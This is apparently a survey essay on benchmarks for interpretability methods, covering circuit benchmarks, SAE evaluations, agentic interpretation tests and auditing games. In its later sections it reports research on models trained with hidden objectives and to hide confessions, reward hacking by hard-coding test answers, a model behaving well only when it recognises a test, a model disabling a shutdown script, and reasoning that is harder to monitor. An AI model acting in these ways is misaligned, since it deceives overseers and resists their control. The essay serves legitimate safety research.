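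The 2025 BlackboxNLP competition partly tested the second possibility. Arad and colleagues report that one team entered two versions of DAS that add a non-linear step during training. In Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the average scores for facts about cities by 9 to 12 points. The more flexible version gained 3 or 4 points on answer position in multiple-choice questions. The team submitted only the simpler version for the carry, where it averaged 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Both reached 65% at their best layer.

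Better evidence that the algorithm is wrong comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which used DAS on Llama-3.1-8B to look for the two numbers and their total instead of a carry. The paper tested ordinary addition and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" For the calendar and clock questions, swapping either input just before the MLP block in layer 18 had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. After that block, swapping the total worked almost every time. Addition followed the same pattern.

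The model apparently computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the model's representation of the total from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting cases where it answered 114 instead of 14. They traced the calculation to 28 neurons, in groups that track the total in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. A cycle of length 10 gives the last digit. A model that adds this way might not need a separate carry step, but they did not test for one.

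So the objection is right that MIB tests the researcher's algorithm as well as the method, because a low score can mean either that DAS failed to find the carry or that the model doesn't represent one. The ranking of methods is still informative when some of them clearly succeed, as they do with the position of the right answer. When every score is close to the baseline, as they are for Gemma, we can't use the task to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

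When a hypothesis gets a middling score, the pattern of successes and failures is often informative. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always work. They tested this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C". At one place in the model, swapping the features they thought held the final answer worked 78% of the time. The successes came mainly from inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer was simply C. The features held C rather than the final answer, and the failures pointed to "A and B" as a missing variable. Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same output.

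They also examined how Gemma-2 finds one item in a list of ten groups, such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis that it looks the item up by position held for the first three groups and the last, but not for those in between. Since the procedure searches for inputs where the swaps work, high scores within a group of inputs are partly guaranteed. Li and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Using position alone, the classifier picked out inputs on which swaps worked 90% of the time.

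Conversely, a method can score well with the wrong algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm by some non-linear transformation of its activations. In practice, they reached 100% IIA on IOI in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The theorem is a reason for caution about the gains in the competition, though it does not make DAS scores meaningless, because DAS in its usual form only allows rotations. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. One possible control is to run the same method on randomised copies of the network.

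### Different right answers

In MIB, an output is correct if it matches an algorithm's prediction. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Jing Huang and colleagues that MIB partly incorporates, uses facts about cities instead. If the continent stored for Paris is replaced with Tokyo's, the model should complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia", but its answer for the language spoken in Paris should still be French. In MIB's version, the answer should change in half of the tests and stay the same in the other half. Swapping the whole vector averages only 45% to 53% because it changes everything at once.

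RAVEL assumes only that the model stores each attribute separately, which is much less than the carry test assumes, but this can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues used a variant of DAS designed to isolate one attribute from the others, swapping a city's language in Llama-3.1 worked in only 14.3% of new cases. The success rate was about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, but swapping English for English should change nothing, so features unrelated to language would also pass.

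CausalGym (Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts, 2024) compares methods on grammar. Moving a grammatical feature from one sentence into another should make the model choose the word that the first sentence's grammar calls for. For instance, moving the number of a plural subject into a sentence with a singular one should turn "is" into "are". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this approach with DAS on pairs of nearly identical sentences. Its score measures how far the swap shifts probability from one sentence's word to the other's, so a method gets credit for moving the model in the right direction even if the top answer stays the same. A strong result shows that the features control a grammatical choice, but not how the model makes it.

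SAEBench (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, covers only SAEs. It faces the hardest problem, because nobody knows what a language model's true features are, so it relies on indirect signs of quality. One test checks whether a simple classifier can recognise a property, such as a person's profession, from a handful of SAE features. Another has a language model label a feature, then checks whether a second model can use the label to predict when the feature is active. The suite also includes RAVEL.

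Some of these signs are misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of SAEBench's tests, which Chanin helped create. Two ablate the SAE features most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. With 500 features ablated, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, one of the two ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

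The other tests are more consistent, but most can't distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds, and only seven of 34 measures separated the variants more than chance would. The most reliable test uses a classifier on 113 datasets, up from five in SAEBench's original version.

### SAEs tested on planted features

Artificial data can provide the ground truth that SAEBench lacks. Researchers choose a set of feature directions, add up a few at a time to make artificial activations, and check whether an SAE recovers the directions. The idea is the same as in known-circuit models, except that no network is involved.

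*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog", and some tend to occur together. The paper matched each SAE feature to its closest planted feature and used F1 to measure how well the SAE feature predicted when the planted one was active. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real occurrences that are found, and a perfect score is 1. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974. Each SAE had only 4,096 features, so even a perfect score would have left three quarters of the planted features unmatched.

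In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead counted how many planted features an SAE finds. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with SAEs of matching size. When some features were much more common than others, as is probably true of real models, three of the four SAE types found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth found 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers often take as a sign of a good SAE.

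This test may be too harsh, because fitting 3,200 features into 100 dimensions makes them overlap heavily. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a milder overlap but concede that nobody knows the right setting for a real language model. Both tests also assume that features are straight directions. SAEs were designed for features of that kind, though, so failing there is still a bad sign.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a check on real activations, mainly from Gemma-2, by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or allowed to move only slightly from them. These were partly random SAEs for a trained network, whereas the *Dead Salmons* paper discusses SAEs trained on random networks. The partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and classification (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). A good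 score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features.

### Grading descriptions

A researcher who has found the right features or components still has to describe in words what they do. Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues released an early benchmark for this, FIND, in 2023. It gives an AI system a function that the system can run but not inspect, and grades the system's description of what the function does. The correct descriptions are known because the benchmark's makers wrote the functions, but the functions are not components of a working circuit.

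AgenticInterpBench (June 2026), which Khan and colleagues built from 84 InterpBench models, does use working circuits. An AI agent receives a model, its circuit and five input-output examples. It must give each component in the circuit (163 across all the models) one of five role tags, describe what the component does, and say what task the whole circuit performs. In the model for the "x" program, for example, the MLP block is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator". The correct answers come from the original program.

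Khan and colleagues also built an agent, HyVE, which inspects the activity of one component at a time, proposes a role for it, and writes code to test the proposal by ablation or patching. If the test fails, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. These grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of ten tasks.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Description scores run from 0 to 1.

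| Model running HyVE | Tags correct | Description score | Tasks correct | Code that ran without error | Roles correct in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | – |

The tags are the easiest part. An agent that answered "mapper" every time would get 44% of them right, because 72 of the 163 components have that tag. The description scores are more informative, and the best is well below 1. The three stronger models mostly proposed roles that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

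An agent can also name the task without understanding the circuit, since it sees examples of inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from HyVE, accuracy on tasks fell by 14 points with Gemini and by 1 to 10 points with the other models.

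The Llama test is harder to grade because no program specifies the right answers. Khan and colleagues worked out the reference roles with their own interventions, and three people judged the agents' descriptions. Some components in this circuit carry information about the answer but have little effect when ablated. Gemini often treated these components as causes and got seven of the ten roles wrong, although it had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the results show that doing well on small known circuits doesn't guarantee doing well on natural ones.

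## Should methods be judged by practical results instead?

Benchmarks such as InterpBench and MIB score a method on how well it finds the parts of a model that carry out a task. Some researchers would rather score it on how well it helps someone do something useful, such as finding a flaw in a model before its developer releases it. One advantage is that methods can then be compared even when their results take different forms. For example, one person could use a list of edges and another a set of SAE features to look for the same flaw, even though nobody can compute the overlap between the two.

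### An engineer's objections

Stephen Casper argued for practical tests in a 2023 series of essays. He complained that researchers showed off their best examples, studied toy tasks, depended on many hours of expert labour, and rarely produced a tool that an engineer would choose over the alternatives.

A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that anyone who looks at enough of them will find a few that seem to make sense. Casper argued that if researchers present only those, the field will favour methods with an impressive best case over methods that work reliably. He also wanted researchers to report how they chose their tasks, since readers otherwise can't tell how many they tried and dropped.

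He objected to toy tasks because their algorithms are too easy to guess. A person can think of a plausible algorithm for IOI before looking inside the model, but engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write the algorithm down. Confirming an easy guess is poor evidence that a method will work on those problems.

Casper was also wary of claims to have found the subnetwork that does a task. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that deleting weights from a random network, without changing the rest, can leave a network that performs well. A search that removes whatever hurts performance may therefore be building a circuit instead of finding one. The same concern applies to the three-edge IOI circuit.

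Casper proposed judging a tool by whether it helps people predict what a model will do on new inputs, change what it does, or replace it with a simpler program. He wanted each tool compared with every rival method, including those that don't examine the model's internals. For example, feature visualisation creates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested whether such images help people predict a neuron's responses, and found that people did better with ordinary photographs that activate it. A reader of Casper's essay replied that synthetic images can show which part of a photograph the neuron responds to. Casper accepted that the two kinds of image work well together, but thought that early tests would have helped the field more than intuition did.

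He objected only to how much of the field's effort went into exploratory work, not to the work itself. He praised the ablation tests in the IOI study, but said that such studies should also have tried to debug a model or plant a backdoor in one.

### Finding planted trojans

In 2023, Casper and colleagues built a practical test by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears in the image. The triggers were small patches, visual styles covering the whole image, or ordinary objects.

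The team first tried 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Even on images that contained the trigger, these methods often failed to highlight it. Seven other methods create images from the network itself, without access to the trigger. People used these images to choose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they were right about half the time, compared with one time in eight for guessing.

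This test scores very different tools on the same scale, against a known correct answer. But the multiple-choice format makes the task easier than a real search for flaws, where nobody supplies a list that includes the right answer. Finding a trigger also doesn't explain how the network gets from the trigger to the wrong answer, so the results don't show whether a method reveals mechanisms or just produces suggestive pictures.

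### Auditing games

An auditing game is a similar test for language models. One group secretly trains a model to have some objective, and other groups try to work out what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or its training data, so the result doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more.

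People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach from one model to 56.

Llama 3.3 70B was trained to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 sample conversations that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

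These models often confessed when asked, which a model that was really hiding something might not do. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected confessions and had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone (supervised fine-tuning). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and these models kept their secrets better.

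An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then chats with a model and makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if another language model judges any guess to be right. The researchers gave the agent one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times for each combination of tool and model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's activations | Success rate |
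|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three, with prompts the agent writes | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. All three helped a lot when a second model generated many varied prompts, but didn't help at all when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

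Tools that read or change activations did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had only supervised fine-tuning against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO models they lowered it by more than three percentage points. SAEs helped on one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two chat-based tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to refine their tools, so the result may overstate how much SAEs help.

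A tool can score low on AuditBench because the agent using it fails to follow up on a good clue. In one case, the model under investigation cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. SAEs picked up features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with its investigator, much as MIB's tests of the carry measure a method together with a proposed algorithm. The tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

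### A known behaviour with an unknown mechanism

Each AuditBench model has a known planted behaviour, but the components that produce it are unknown, whereas InterpBench models have known circuits. An agent can therefore get full marks on AuditBench for a correct guess made for a bad reason, and researchers can't use the benchmark to check whether a given SAE feature causes the behaviour. However, AuditBench uses a 70-billion-parameter model, far larger than any in InterpBench.

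AuditBench also shows how poorly a ranking can generalise. Across the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model (documents and supervised fine-tuning) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and KTO), where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark made only of the easiest kind would have suggested that reading activations is generally helpful. The 56 models differ only in their fine-tuning, and behaviours that emerge during ordinary training may differ from these planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones.

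Newer tools have done better on tests of this kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents given these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. MIB's circuit track could not score this method because it produces no circuit.

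A critical post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may generate descriptions of thoughts the other model doesn't have. An audit with a planted answer offers some protection, because the agent gets no credit if a false description leads it to the wrong answer. Someone investigating a real model has no known answer to check against, so they have to rely on the method's track record or on independent checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check the findings from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

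Individual neurons may also be useful for auditing. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but it requires a copy of the original model.

### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team began judging its work mainly by practical results in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and then looks for a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in a current model that tracks progress towards that goal.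 They advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, including plain prompting.

Their main evidence is their own experience with SAEs. For much of 2024 they measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what error was low enough, or what an SAE with a lower error would be good for. Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more from practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. SAEs were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a person or place, but the team decided that this didn't justify the effort going into them.

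Another of their examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, when the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. More elaborate directions from SAEs worked no better. This is the kind of comparison Casper wanted in 2024, when he complained that Anthropic was showing off edits made with SAE features without comparing them to simpler ways of changing a model.

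Sometimes the simplest method doesn't require looking inside the model. In one DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they ended the investigation.

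This approach still leaves room for circuit research. Nanda and colleagues accept falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone. But they hold work on GPT-2 small and toy models to a higher standard, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that don't generalise. They also think researchers who want to reverse-engineer a whole network should be judged by what their explanations make possible rather than by how closely those explanations approximate the network.

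### When success on a proxy generalises

Any proxy can stop measuring progress towards its goal once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such confessions but miss a model that lies strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility a Review of a Pragmatic Vision* supports the new approach but calls this its main risk.

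The Sonnet experiment had the same difficulty. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. All of them would count as complete successes under a score based on what the model mentions. Optimising for more blackmail would be worse, since the highest-scoring direction might simply make the model behave badly. To interpret the 8%, the researchers need to know whether the subtraction removed the model's awareness of the test and did little else, which is a question about mechanism.

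*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, makes this argument more generally. Future models will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work on them, or at least notice when it is about to fail. Knowing only that the method works doesn't allow this, just as a person who fixed a program by changing settings until the error went away can't tell whether the fix will last.

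Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning shows what a behavioural score can miss. Unlearning methods are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and the usual evidence that they work is that the model does worse on questions about that knowledge. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at individual neurons helped to show how. Two methods could score the same even if one had erased the facts and the other had only blocked access to them.

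Reading a model's written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but recent models have also weakened the case for relying on it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Examining a model's internals could therefore be useful for newer models even if tests on older ones showed no advantage.

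Even so, Lindsey's team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. It used to aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy monitoring methods that read activations. The team also investigates real incidents, often to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The correct explanation of a real incident isn't known in advance, so planted behaviours can help researchers decide how far to trust a method but can't confirm what it finds in a particular case.

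### How much an explanation has to explain

Judging methods by the understanding they provide also has problems. *An Ambitious Vision* concedes that the strongest metrics its author can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Stricter tests also produce less impressive results than those in earlier papers, which discourages researchers from adopting them.

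A high score on a weaker metric may not mean much either. In a dialogue called *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant points out that, measured by average prediction error, GPT-2 small already closes most of the gap between a model with its components ablated and GPT-4. An explanation could therefore account for nearly all of GPT-4's performance and still leave out everything that GPT-4 can do and weaker models can't. This participant estimates that an explanation recovering less than 98% of the performance could lose the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Another participant replies, without settling the question, that the differences that matter for safety probably lie in a few crucial places, and that some of the missing performance comes from the ablation pushing the model into unnatural states.

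The same dialogue discusses induction heads, which have recurred in more language models than any other circuit finding. The participants think that replacing such a head with code that only continues exact repetitions would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of what the head contributes. Induction heads may therefore fit the same description in many models even though it leaves out most of what they do. A practical test might not reveal this, because the task might require only the behaviour that the description covers.

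It is also unclear whether anyone could use a complete explanation. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision* argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that overlooked structure could always invalidate a partial explanation. Backup components and attention heads that work against the right answer make such oversights a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. The commenter still thinks the ambitious approaches are more likely to carry over to very different future systems.

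### Finding the objects first

Another defence of deep case studies is that the field is too young to know what to measure. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued that interpretability researchers had not yet agreed on what they were studying or how to judge results, and compared their work to the early study of cells under the microscope. Biologists had to find cells before they could count them, just as interpretability researchers had to discover backup heads before anyone could design a method such as JuntaLearner to expose them.

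A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a broader version of this argument. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for, especially before developing them. Researchers who pursue only what they expect to pay off within ten years may never make such discoveries. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks these can be enough should usually prefer them. Famous breakthroughs are also a biased sample, since the curious people who found nothing are forgotten. As a compromise, DeepMind lets researchers explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then asks them to show that they can predict or change something.

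Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey's team uses practical tasks mostly as a final check and finds them less helpful during the work. The team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is before finding a direction in the activations that they could test. They might have missed it if they had started with a proxy task. Nanda and colleagues think this approach works for Lindsey's team partly because it has early access to new models, where there is a good chance of finding something interesting.

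The history of research on neurons supports both sides. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its most famous early examples, such as a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including Cammarata, took these examples to mean that networks pack unrelated concepts together and that nobody could study neurons directly, so they turned to tools such as SAEs. Cammarata now mostly blames that classifier's architecture and the weak tools of the time, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

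If this is right (he presents it as a working hypothesis), years of better reconstruction scores were progress on a problem that networks may not have, and it took more case studies to find that out. But a few striking case studies also caused the mistake, which is the problem Casper warned about. Testing the same claims in several architectures might have exposed it much sooner.

Even well-made benchmarks can narrow a field. A method that does well on the standard example, IOI in GPT-2 small, can fail in another model, as the path-scoring method did. MIB limits this risk by including less familiar tasks, and AuditBench does so by training each behaviour into a model in four ways.

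The two camps come closest to agreeing on the value of predictions. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about IOI to predict the effect of redirecting attention heads in GPT-2 medium. The result had no practical use, but the prediction could easily have failed. The experiment tested whether a finding from one task applied to another, which neither a faithfulness score nor a successful audit does.
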